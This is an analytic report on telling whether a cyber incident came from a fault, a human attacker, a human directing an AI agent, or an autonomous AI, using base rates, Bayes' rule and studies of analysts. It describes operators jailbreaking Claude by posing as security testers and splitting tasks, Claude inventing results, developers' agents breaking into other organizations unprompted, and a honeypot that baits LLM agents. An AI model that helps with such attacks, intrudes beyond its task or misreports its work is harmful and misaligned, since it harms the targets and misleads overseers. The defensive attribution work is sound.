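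A person began each operation by choosing a target. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the target's network, found weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

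An investigator at one of the targets would have seen much the same things as Hugging Face did: rapid automated activity, ordinary security-testing tools and harvested credentials. In the table for July 16, none of this would have counted against either a person directing an AI agent or autonomous AI. Anthropic could tell that people were in charge because it could see the instructions and approvals in the operators' accounts.

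That is also the weak point of the case, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic could check it. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticizes the report for lacking indicators of compromise, details such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders look for the same intruder in their own systems. A BleepingComputer article reposted by Digitpatrox says Anthropic did not answer requests for technical information, and quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff". According to The Stack, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. LeCun is a prominent supporter of open models, so he has an interest in the matter too.

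The missing details matter most for the claim about China. The Stack quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, but the company published almost nothing that would let a reader judge this. The estimate of 80 to 90 percent, which Anthropic based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, is also open to doubt. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts question how autonomous the operation was.

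These criticisms do little to weaken the attribution to a human attacker. If Claude did less than Anthropic thinks, the operators did more, and the case is closer to a person working by hand. None of these critics suggests that Claude chose the targets. GTG-1002 is therefore a reasonable example of a human attacker using an AI agent, but poor evidence of exactly how much the humans did.

The malware catalog Malpedia lists 37 more labels of the same type under a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026.

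### Which observations tell the causes apart

#### Speed

Anthropic argues that a sustained rate of several operations per second proves that a model was doing the work and not merely advising someone. This is a fair argument about AI use, but the rate doesn't indicate whether a human was directing the model, since the GTG-1002 operators needed only a few minutes to direct hours of activity.

Pauses might be a better clue. If an intruder stops for a few minutes before each serious escalation, a person may be giving approval. But an agent may also stop to wait for computing power or a slow program, and an operator who gives all the orders at the start leaves no such pauses.

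#### The aim

An aim that no ordinary attacker would have is one of the best signs of autonomous AI. The council calendars on RubyGems and the test answers at Hugging Face were each of little use to anyone without a specific task that needed them.

The opposite inference is weaker, because an agent may steal passwords, customer records or money if these help it finish its task. A valuable haul therefore doesn't prove that a person wanted it. Restraint doesn't do much to distinguish an agent from a person either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, but a competent spy would also be cautious and avoid damage.

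An intruder's aim often becomes clear late, because in the first hours the intruder may have only looked around and collected credentials, as almost every intruder does.

#### A change just beforehand

If a service fails minutes after a technician installs an update, the update is an obvious possible cause. Restoring the previous version is a good test, because this should remove a fault caused by the update but not an intruder. Timing alone is weaker evidence, because a large company changes its software many times a day, so some change will have come shortly before almost any incident.

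The start of an AI test or training run can be a clue in the same way. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and its agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 8. Hugging Face could not have noticed the timing because it didn't know about the tests. An AI company that hears of an unexplained intrusion elsewhere can take minutes to compare the dates with its own schedule.

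An incident can also look like a fault when it isn't one. An engineer who blamed heavy load for the July 4 outage at OpenAI would have been right about the immediate cause but missed the unauthorized user account.

#### Names and labels

Names that seem to identify the culprit, like the "oai" in the RubyGems packages, are easy to fake, but they are tempting to rely on because they are easy to understand. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a small consultancy, reported in May that a malicious repository on Hugging Face had impersonated an OpenAI project called Privacy Filter. The repository became the platform's top trending item, and users downloaded it about 244,000 times before it was removed. The program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

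The consultancy's bulletin is a weak source for the exact figures. The impersonators were also trying to attract victims and probably didn't care what investigators thought, but the case shows how easy it is to put OpenAI's name on something. A label becomes useful when it agrees with evidence that would be hard to copy, such as the shared habits that linked the RubyGems agents to the agents on the German wiki.

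An AI system's account of its own actions needs the same caution. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. For instance, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. An agent's notes may therefore describe a break-in that never happened. People's messages to an AI system can also be false. The GTG-1002 operators claimed to be doing security tests, and an investigator who believed them would have taken this as proof that nobody meant any harm.

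### Looking for deception

Heuer warns analysts against rejecting the possibility of deception merely because they have seen no sign of it, since a competent deceiver leaves few signs. He applies the point to India's 1998 nuclear tests, before which US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. If analysts had listed the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, they would have had to ask whether they could expect to see any indication of it. He recommends asking that question whenever an analyst is about to write "there is no evidence that".

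An analyst in 2026 should consider whether a human attacker is posing as a runaway AI. Neither RubyGems nor Hugging Face was such a case, but an attacker could have reasons to try it. The police would start by asking an AI company for its records, and a hostile government might be pleased to see its rival halt useful systems. Conversely, an AI company might prefer to blame an outside attacker for something its own model had done.

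Heuer suggests that analysts put themselves in the deceiver's place and work out how the deception could be done, what it would require and what it would gain. Someone posing as a runaway AI could easily fake the labels, and any capable agent would provide the speed. Borrowing a research harness is only slightly harder. A pointless aim is much harder to fake, because the attacker has to spend the whole break-in on something useless or at least hide the real theft behind it. The hardest thing to fake is a match with an AI company's private records.

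Heuer also suggests noting in the table how easily someone could have faked each item. On July 16, a person using an AI agent could easily have faked the evidence in both rows that counted against a person working by hand. But someone using an agent belongs in the column for a human directing an AI agent, which already had no marks against it. The possibility of deception therefore would not have changed the ranking, but it would have been another reason not to lean towards autonomous AI.

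### Weaknesses built into the table

The simple count gives every inconsistency the same weight. Suppose investigators recovered a genuine message in which a person ordered an agent to break into Hugging Face. That would be enough to reject autonomous AI, yet that hypothesis would have only one mark against it. The hypothesis that a person worked by hand would have three, because the message also counts against someone who uses no agent. The count would therefore make it look less likely than a hypothesis that was certainly false. Heuer foresaw this problem, so he used a double minus for especially strong evidence in his own example and insisted that analysts make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the table. Neither safeguard helps an official who sees only the totals.

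The letters are also crude, because a C can mean either that an item is barely possible under a hypothesis or that it is exactly what one would expect. A security-research harness is close to what one would expect if an AI company is running a security test, whereas a criminal could use one or choose from many other tools. The row therefore leaned slightly towards autonomous AI, but the table didn't show this because both hypotheses were marked C. Heuer's optional refinement would show it, because the analyst estimates how probable each item is under each hypothesis.

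An analyst can also count the same evidence twice. An agent harness is the sort of program that starts thousands of actions in temporary sandboxes, so once the analyst accepts that the intruder used one, the number of actions adds little evidence. The two marks against a person working by hand are therefore worth little more than one. Hugging Face also reported a specially made malicious dataset and a control channel that kept moving between public services. Adding both would raise the count against a fault from three to five, but all the rows would still come from the same company's reading of the same logs. If that reading were wrong, several of the marks would be wrong too.

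The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the hypotheses. Two survive in the table for July 16, and a reader who mistook equal counts of marks against them for equal chances would give autonomous AI one chance in two. If the analyst split autonomous AI into an escaped company test, an agent straying from a customer's ordinary task, and a stolen model that nobody controls, none of the three would have marks against it. The same reader would then give autonomous AI three chances in four with no new evidence. Merging hypotheses can hide a finding. For example, a single "human attacker" column would also have no marks, because a person with an AI agent fits every row, so the official would not learn that a person working by hand was unlikely.

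The hypotheses are also supposed to exclude one another, but real causes can overlap. An official who read "fault: rejected" on July 16 might not have thought to ask about defects like those in OpenAI's test.

Finally, the table has no separate place for base rates. An analyst could add one as a row, since Heuer allows assumptions on the list of evidence, but it would count as a single mark whether one cause was twice as common as another or a thousand times as common. On July 16, base rates were the main thing left to consider. Analysts knew of many people who had attacked with the help of AI tools, and of hardly any AI agents that had broken into another organization unprompted. Without further evidence, they would have had good reason to think a person more likely, which would have been wrong about Hugging Face but probably right about most similar-looking intrusions.

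## Base rates for each cause and how to update them with evidence

An analyst first has to choose a reference class, the group of past incidents that the new one most resembles. The choice depends on whether the incident first looks like an outage, an intrusion, or an automated system behaving oddly, as the flood of junk packages at RubyGems did. When OpenAI's package server went down on July 4, 2026, the staff on call saw only an outage, and a day later they saw signs of an intruder. The best first guess changed from a fault to a human attacker, even though the cause was the same on both days, because most outages are faults and most intrusions have a person behind them.

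### Outages

The most useful official figures on outages come from European telecoms. Operators must report serious incidents to their national regulator, which sends summaries to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers 188 of these reports, 178 of which concerned a loss of service. User hours are the number of users affected multiplied by the hours they went without service.

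| Root cause in 2024 | Incidents | Share | User hours lost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 |

System failures and human errors are both faults, so faults caused almost four in five of these incidents. Storms and floods caused another 13 percent, but investigators seldom mistake those for an attack. Malicious action caused 8 percent, and most of the damage seems to have been physical. Arson, cable cuts and cable theft account for all 184 million user hours in the last row. If hackers caused any of the 15 malicious incidents, users lost very little time as a result.

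The same data supports asking what changed just before an incident. Faulty software changes and updates played a part in 14 percent of the incidents, but users lost 515 million hours to them, compared with 331 million to cable cuts.

These are large failures of phone and internet networks, and the mix of causes changes when other sectors are included. On June 18, 2026, ENISA's incident database held 1,508 incidents for 2024 and 1,954 for 2025. System failures contributed to 50 percent of them in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025, while malicious actions rose from 31 to 48 percent. The shares overlap because one incident can have several causes. Such a large shift in one year probably owes more to what organizations report than to what goes wrong. In October 2024 the EU replaced its separate telecom reporting rules with a directive covering many sectors, and the database includes near misses and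 cyber threats only from 2025.

User hours don't give a reliable base rate either, because a few very large incidents dominate the totals. Malicious actions accounted for a third of the hours lost in 2024 and 9 percent in 2025. The cause of about one in four of the 2025 incidents is recorded as "unknown".

US figures on power cuts are less helpful. Utilities report major disturbances on the Department of Energy's *Form DOE-417*, which has separate boxes for a physical attack, a reportable cyber incident and any other cyber event that interrupts operations. A utility that ticks one of these has to file within an hour, so its choice reflects a first impression of the cause. Thunder Said Energy, a consultancy, attributes 40 percent of US power cuts over the past decade to weather, 25 percent to failures of the grid itself, and 35 percent to physical incidents, vandalism or sabotage. That last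 group mixes accidents with attacks, which an analyst needs to separate. The 35 percent figure may also overstate the chance that a large blackout is sabotage. The median act of sabotage cuts off 2,000 customers, while the average power cut affects 80,000, although a median and an average aren't strictly comparable.

For a large outage with no other details, a starting estimate of at least 80 percent for a fault and under 10 percent for a human attacker seems reasonable. An official told only that there has been "an incident" should ask whether something stopped working or someone got in.

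### Intrusions

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organizations contributed cases, including law enforcement agencies, insurance brokers and companies that respond to break-ins. A breach here means data definitely reached someone who had no right to it, whether or not anyone broke in.

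Mistakes account for 8 percent of the breaches. In nearly all the rest, someone meant to do harm or at least break the rules: 61 percent were system intrusions, 17 percent social engineering (tricking a person into helping), 10 percent simple attacks on web applications, and 3 percent misuse of legitimate access. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a security company's summary, attributes 88 percent of attacks to outsiders and 12 percent to insiders, including people who made honest mistakes.

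The base rate for a human attacker in an intrusion is therefore around nine in ten, but the share for faults has changed a lot. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts mistakes at 25 percent of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12 percent in 2025 and 8 percent in 2026. Staff surely didn't become three times as careful in two years, but the share would also fall if hacking grew while mistakes stayed level, or if contributors sent in a different mix of cases. An analyst still using the 2024 figure would start by giving a fault about three times the weight that the 2026 figure supports.

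These figures don't give a base rate for autonomous AI. Verizon's coding scheme records who was behind a breach, such as an outside criminal or a careless employee, and sorts their actions into malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Someone using it would probably have coded the Hugging Face break-in as hacking by an outsider, the same as for a criminal. The data also stops in October 2025, before any AI company had disclosed such a case. ENISA's database has no category for autonomous AI either, so a regulator would have to choose among "malicious actions", "other" and "unknown".

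Human attackers who use AI tools, by contrast, are now common. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's estimate that attackers used AI in one of every four breaches over the past year, up 56 percent from the 2025 figure. The estimate includes faked voices and faces as well as AI-enabled malware. If the only evidence is signs that an intruder used AI, the cause is therefore much more likely to be a person with AI tools than an AI system acting autonomously.

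### Odd automated behavior

Nobody seems to publish the causes of incidents in which an automated system behaves strangely. The nearest substitute is a count of AI agents among the programs that attack servers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server that invites remote logins and records what each visitor does. Its designers planted instructions that a language model might obey and an ordinary attack script would ignore. They also timed the visitors' responses, since a model usually answers faster than a person can type. In about three months, the decoy attracted 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents.

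The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had recorded 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025. Fourteen visitors had passed the test with the planted instructions, which is less than one per million interactions. Three of them had also passed the timing test, or about one per 5.5 million. The 14 came from seven network addresses, two of them almost identical, so there may have been fewer than seven operators.

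These rates compare the number of agents with the number of attempts, and a single address made more than 156,000 attempts, so they don't give the share of attackers who use agents. The decoy would also miss an agent that ignored the planted instructions, and it can't show whether somebody sent the agent. Somebody probably did in most cases, because a random decoy is a likelier target for a person scanning the internet than for an agent doing research. The figures also stop before the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's agents were publishing packages on RubyGems. The decoy still supports a strong starting assumption that hostile automated traffic comes from ordinary scripts, which people write and run.

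### Confirmed cases of autonomous AI

The only direct evidence on autonomous AI is the list of cases that developers have admitted. They began to disclose break-ins by their own models only in July 2026, so the number confirmed during 2025 is zero. GTG-1002, the AI-run spying campaign that Anthropic reported that year, had people in charge. For 2026, the list has at least nine entries:

- OpenAI has four: the German wiki and RubyGems in May, the Australian government systems in June, and Hugging Face in July.
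- Anthropic has four. In September, Infosecurity Magazine reported the fourth incident in which the company's agents had entered other organizations' systems without authorization.
- Meta has at least one.

A total of eight or ten would be just as defensible. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that the RubyGems agents also ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site. Counting RubyDoc.info as a separate victim makes ten. The agents on the wiki and those on RubyGems behaved so alike that they may have been doing the same kind of task for the same project, and counting them together makes eight. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 25 attacks in which AI ran on its own, but some of those may have had a person behind them.

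This is the weakest of the base rates, whichever total an analyst prefers, because it rests on only nine cases. If such cases occur at random, a count of nine is compatible with a true average of anywhere between about four and seventeen.

The cases also come to light months late, as at RubyGems, so the most recent months always look quieter than they were. An analyst who counted at the end of June 2026 would have found no cases, although OpenAI's agents had already entered the wiki, RubyGems and the Australian systems. Some cases may never surface, because a developer has to recognize its own agents and then admit their involvement, and if someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine, there may be no developer watching.

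The right denominator for the nine is also unclear. Dividing them by the 22,000 breaches in Verizon's data for the previous year gives about one in 2,400. But Verizon's contributors weren't looking for runaway agents, and an agent that only collects public documents hasn't caused a breach by Verizon's definition.

Anthropic sees both kinds of case, which allows another comparison. jcmunera (2026), a security blogger, describes a part of Verizon's report that covers 793 attackers whom Anthropic caught misusing its model Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. That is about 200 human attackers for each of the company's four autonomous cases. But fewer than 1 percent of the 793, so at most seven, had a risk rating of high or critical. If only those seven could have carried out a serious break-in, there were fewer than two human attackers for each autonomous case. The estimates range from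 1 in 2,400 to more than 1 in 3, depending on who is counted.

Even a well-measured rate would soon be out of date. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that independent researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a rate from 2025 is too low for late 2026. The rate could also fall, at least for a while, if the companies stop testing hacking skills on machines that can reach the internet.

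### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a clue should move a starting estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare two causes directly:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Written out for two causes A and B and a piece of evidence E, this is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

P(A) is the base rate of cause A, and P(E | A) is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is the cause. In the puzzle about the fighter plane at twilight, the pilot's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80 percent against 20). Multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by 4 gives 60 to 85, which is the same 41 percent as before.

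When there are several clues, the analyst multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. This is valid only if the clues are independent given the cause, meaning that once the cause is known, seeing one clue does not change the probability of the others.

A clue that is equally probable under both causes has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change their relative odds. The base rate is easy to neglect, and in an experiment covered in the next section, analysts trained in ACH used it less.

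### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and should not be reused in a real incident. A company's customer database is behaving abnormally. The analyst starts from 85 percent for a fault, 14 percent for a human attacker, with or without AI tools, and 1 percent for autonomous AI. The analyst then gets two clues: something has used a credential without authorization, and it is acting at machine speed with no evident profit. The table tracks 100,000 such incidents, first using these starting figures and then using a second analyst's.

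| | Fault | Human attacker | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of unauthorized credential use | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probability of machine-speed action with no evident profit | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **First analyst's start** | 85,000 | 14,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents that show both clues | 85 | 980 | 420 |
| Result | 6% | 66% | 28% |
| **Second analyst's start** | 85,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
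| Incidents that show both clues | 85 | 700 | 2,100 |
| Result | 3% | 24% | 73% |

Unauthorized credential use would appear in 2 percent of the first analyst's 85,000 faults, or 1,700. Five percent of those, or 85, would also show the second clue. The same steps leave 980 incidents caused by human attackers and 420 caused by autonomous AI. Autonomous AI would therefore account for 28 percent of the 1,485 incidents that show both clues.

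The credential clue provides most of the evidence against a fault, since it is 35 times more likely under either of the other causes. But it is equally likely under a human attacker and autonomous AI. Only the second clue separates those two. It is six times more likely under autonomous AI, which raises the odds of autonomous AI against a human attacker from 1:14 to 6:14.

The second analyst agrees about every clue but starts from 10 percent for a human attacker and 5 percent for autonomous AI. The starting odds of autonomous AI against a human attacker are therefore 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 14, and under Bayes' rule the final odds also differ by a factor of seven. With a fault fixed at 85 percent, the evidence leaves autonomous AI and a human attacker equally likely if autonomous AI starts at about 2.1 percent. With only nine known cases and no agreed total to divide them by, analysts can't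 tell whether the starting figure should be 1, 2 or 5 percent.

An analyst who reports "28 percent" would therefore give an official a figure that a colleague with the same evidence could replace with 73. It would be more honest to report that a fault is unlikely on either assumption, at 3 to 6 percent, and that the choice between a person and an AI system acting alone depends on how common the latter is. The analyst can then give both results with the starting rate behind each. (Whether either figure would justify a halt depends on what a mistake would cost, a subject for the section on briefing an official.)

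A strong enough clue would bring the two analysts close to agreement. Suppose they found a third clue, perhaps a match with an AI company's own records, that was 100 times more likely under autonomous AI than under either other cause. The first analyst would then reach 97.5 percent and the second more than 99. The best use of the next hour is probably to look for such a clue rather than argue about the base rate.

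The likelihoods are also uncertain. Verizon found that credential abuse was the way in for only 13 percent of breaches, excluding errors and insider misuse. If the first clue means the intruder first got in with a stolen credential, 0.7 is far too high. Using 0.13 for both a human attacker and autonomous AI would raise the first analyst's probability of a fault from 6 percent to about 25. The second clue may also be getting less useful as more attackers use AI tools. If a human attacker would act at machine speed with no evident profit 30 percent of the time instead of 10, the first analyst's probability of autonomous AI drops from 28 percent to 12.

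### When clues overlap

Multiplying the probabilities of the two clues can give a badly wrong result if the clues are not independent. A fault that involves unauthorized credential use is usually a program running under the wrong account, and programs run at machine speed and profit nobody. Once the analyst knows about the credential, the second clue might have a probability of 0.8 under a fault, instead of the table's 0.05. Then 1,360 of the 85,000 faults would show both clues, instead of 85. A fault, nearly ruled out under the table's figures, becomes the first analyst's leading explanation at 49 percent, followed by a human attacker at 36 percent and autonomous AI at 15 percent.

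Overlap can also push the result towards autonomous AI. Suppose that the firewall's log and the database's log both show machine-speed activity with no evident profit. Both logs record the same fact, but an analyst who treats it as two clues multiplies by 6 twice instead of once, which raises the figure for autonomous AI from 28 to 71 percent. That mistake moves the answer almost as far as starting with five times the base rate did.

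An analyst who changes the reference class partway through also counts evidence twice, though less obviously. The credential clue is what makes the incident look like an intrusion. After that clue alone, the first analyst would give a fault 14 percent, a human attacker 80 percent and autonomous AI 6 percent, which is not far from Verizon's split between mistakes and deliberate acts. The analyst can reach roughly these figures by starting from outages and applying the clue, or by starting from the figures for intrusions, but starting from intrusions and then applying the clue uses the credential twice.

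Before multiplying the likelihoods of two clues, the analyst should assume each cause in turn and ask how surprising the second clue would be to someone who already knew the first. If it would hardly be surprising, the analyst should treat the two as a single clue.

### Networks that separate attacks from failures

Engineers have tried to make this kind of calculation routine for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as floodgates and power stations. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou, 2020), an opinion paper, argues that most methods for spotting abnormal behavior in these systems cannot tell an attack from a fault. It suggests combining network data with data from the physical process.

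In *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*, Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021) studied a floodgate sensor that reports the wrong water level. Closing the gate at the wrong time delays cargo ships, and opening it at the wrong time floods land. The operator needs to know the cause because replacing the sensor fixes a technical failure but doesn't remove an attacker's access.

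A Bayesian network is a diagram of facts joined by arrows, in which the probability of each fact depends on the facts that point to it. This one has three layers. The top layer contains eight features of the site. Five of them, such as easy physical access to the sensor or a lack of software updates, make an attack a more likely cause. The other three, including poor maintenance and exposure to severe weather, make an accidental failure more likely. The middle layer is the cause, either an attack or a failure. The bottom layer contains nine test results, such as whether a spare sensor also gives wrong readings, or whether the sensor reads correctly after cleaning.

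The top layer replaces a single base rate for every floodgate with a starting probability that fits this gate, which is a sensible way to handle the choice of reference class. The bottom layer may be the most practical part, because an operator can clean a sensor and have a new clue within the hour.

The researchers had no incident data. Dutch experts told them that there had been few or no attacks on this infrastructure, and the records of technical failures were confidential, so the researchers used expert estimates instead. Fourteen people with experience of safety or security in control systems helped to choose the features and tests. Ten who knew the Dutch water sector estimated the probabilities, and the researchers averaged their answers with equal weights.

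Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, far too many to ask anyone about. The researchers used a formula called the DeMorgan model, which needs only nine estimates:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − L) × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …] × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

Each attack feature that is present has a v, the probability that this feature on its own would make an attack the cause. L covers routes to an attack that nobody listed. Each failure feature that is present has a d, the probability that this feature would keep the cause accidental. Suppose, with invented values, that L is 0.05, easy access has a v of 0.4, and poor maintenance has a d of 0.5. The bracket is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.43, and multiplying it by 1 − 0.5 gives a probability of attack of about 22 percent. With the experts' averaged estimates, the probability of attack is 97 percent for a gate with all five attack features and no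 failure features, and 2 percent if all three failure features are also present.

The researchers demonstrated the network on two scenarios. In one, a neglected sensor exposed to biological fouling read correctly after cleaning, and the network rated a failure as the most likely cause. In the other, the sensor was well maintained but easy to reach, the spare sensor was also wrong, and the network rated an attack as the most likely cause. Both results agree with common sense, but the researchers chose the scenarios, so this shows only that the network behaves as they intended. They had no real floodgate or test installation to try it on. They say that the probabilities hold only for one type of Dutch floodgate in a particular context, and that further testing is needed to establish how much confidence an operator should place in the results.

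Adding autonomous AI to such a network would be difficult. The DeMorgan model works only for variables with two states, so a third cause would need a different formula. The network also has no arrows between the tests, so it treats their results as independent once the cause is known. As in the worked example, that assumption is doubtful, because suspicious network traffic and abnormal readings from other equipment would often appear together during an attack. Setting the probabilities would be the hardest part. Experts on floodgates could at least draw on experience of sensor failures, whereas experts on autonomous AI would be estimating from the same handful of cases as everyone else.

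## What experiments show about structured techniques

A 2009 US government handbook for analysts called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) "a highly effective technique" for problems with a lot of data, but cited no evidence for this, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. They and others have tested ACH, mostly on small groups, and found little or no gain in accuracy. Two simple corrections to the analysts' probabilities, which anyone can make once the analysis is finished, improved accuracy much more.

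### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested 50 UK intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Twenty-five, picked at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to follow the method's eight steps. The other 25 took the course after the experiment. They could work however they liked, but were instructed to compare all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives.

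Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The briefing gave each tribe's share of the population and the percentage of its members who had each of 12 features, such as being under 40, having a job or speaking a certain language. It also listed which of these features the man had. If the features are independent of one another within each tribe, as the experimenters assumed, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that he belonged to each tribe.

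| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if the analyst ignores base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

The last column, which isn't from the experimenters, applies Bayes' rule to the same 12 percentages but starts from equal shares for the four tribes. An analyst who weighed every feature correctly but forgot the base rates would have named Acanda, the rarest tribe.

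Both groups did badly. On average, the ACH group's probabilities were 26 percentage points away from the correct ones, compared with 21 points for the other group and 33 for numbers picked at random. The difference between the groups may be due to chance. The plausible range runs from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to increasing it by 11, so the experiment doesn't prove that ACH does harm, but any benefit is probably small.

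Heuer meant the table to give a rough ranking, not exact probabilities, so Mandel and colleagues also compared each analyst's ranking of the tribes with the correct one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the ACH group averaged 0.29 and the other group 0.24, so the two groups did about equally well.

ACH did help analysts rate how useful each feature was for identifying the tribe. The ACH group's ratings agreed much better with a mathematical measure of usefulness than the other group's did (0.68 against 0.17, on a similar scale). But the ACH analysts who were best at this were hardly any more accurate about the tribes than the rest of their group, whereas in the other group the better raters were also more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the counting rule is the cause, because it makes analysts ignore the evidence in favor of a hypothesis, but they acknowledge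 that this explanation is speculative.

Their other complaint about the counting rule, which is easier to check, is that nobody has defined how strong an inconsistency must be to get a double minus. Suppose three analysts agree that five clues count mildly against a human attacker and three count more heavily against autonomous AI. All three analysts score the human attacker −5. The first gives each of the three heavier clues a double minus, which puts autonomous AI at −6 and makes a human attacker look more likely. The second gives only two of them a double minus and gets a tie. The third gives none of them a double minus, scores autonomous AI −3, and concludes that it caused the incident.

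### What the trained analysts did with the table

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. Some of the untrained analysts showed too little working to be assessed on every point, so the totals in the last column vary.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
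| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Judged by inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH requires | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

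The first row is the most worrying for attribution. Nearly all of the analysts trained in ACH left out the base rates, even though the briefing stated them plainly, because ACH has no step that uses them. Half of the untrained analysts left them out too, so ACH isn't the only cause, but the course seems to have made the problem worse.

Most of the trained analysts also broke the counting rule, and 19 of them added up the evidence for each hypothesis as well as the evidence against it. The experiment may therefore have tested misuse of ACH, and Dhami and colleagues accept that ACH as Heuer designed it needs its own test. But the analysts had just been trained and had the steps in front of them, and a busy team in an incident is unlikely to follow the steps more faithfully. Breaking the rule was arguably sensible, since it kept information that ACH discards. The UK's Defence Intelligence organization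 also departs from Heuer's method in its own manual, which tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

The instructions told the 25 untrained analysts to consider every hypothesis, and 16 of them drew a table of hypotheses and evidence without being asked. The experiment therefore compared ACH with fairly careful analysis, and can't show whether ACH is better than jumping to a conclusion.

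### Evidence of doubtful reliability

In the tribe problem, the analysts could trust every fact. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a problem with less certain evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online, rather than professional analysts, and asked them to judge whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence consisted of a police background check that called one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and claims by two informants, each with separate grades for the source's reliability and the information's credibility. Some participants, chosen at random, worked through an online form based on standard ACH software after a one-slide introduction.

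These cases had no correct answer, so Karvetski and Mandel measured whether people's judgments were consistent with their own estimates. Each participant had first turned the grades into probabilities, such as the chance that a "completely reliable" informant's claim is accurate. The experimenters applied Bayes' rule to these estimates and compared the result with the participant's judgment of each case. People favored the hypothesis that their own estimates supported in about 65 percent of cases, with or without ACH. Both groups were also too cautious. Their estimates implied probabilities that were 33 points from an even chance on average, but their judgments were only 13 points from it.

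Three of the cases mirrored the other three, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent person would have given mirrored probabilities. The ACH users' answers departed from this by 22 points on average, and the others' by 18. The difference is small and of borderline statistical significance, but it goes against the common belief that a written procedure at least makes analysts more consistent.

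The ACH users also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. Informants they themselves judged no better than a coin toss still moved their ratings about 30 percent as much as a perfectly reliable informant did. Karvetski and Mandel worry that three worthless sources could balance one good one. In an incident, three anonymous posts blaming a rogue AI might count as much as a genuine server log. Karvetski and Mandel didn't ask the other group for such ratings, so this may be a common human error that ACH does not correct.

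Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method that divides Bayes' theorem into separate estimates, and found that neither improved accuracy or dealt properly with overlapping evidence. ACH users tended to rate two clues that always occurred together as if they were independent, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. The section on base rates describes the same double counting with firewall and database logs.

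### Confirmation bias and the order of the evidence

Heuer designed ACH largely to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. Early tests were somewhat encouraging. In 2000, Robert Folker reported a small experiment in which military analysts who had learned a form of hypothesis testing did better than those who relied on intuition.

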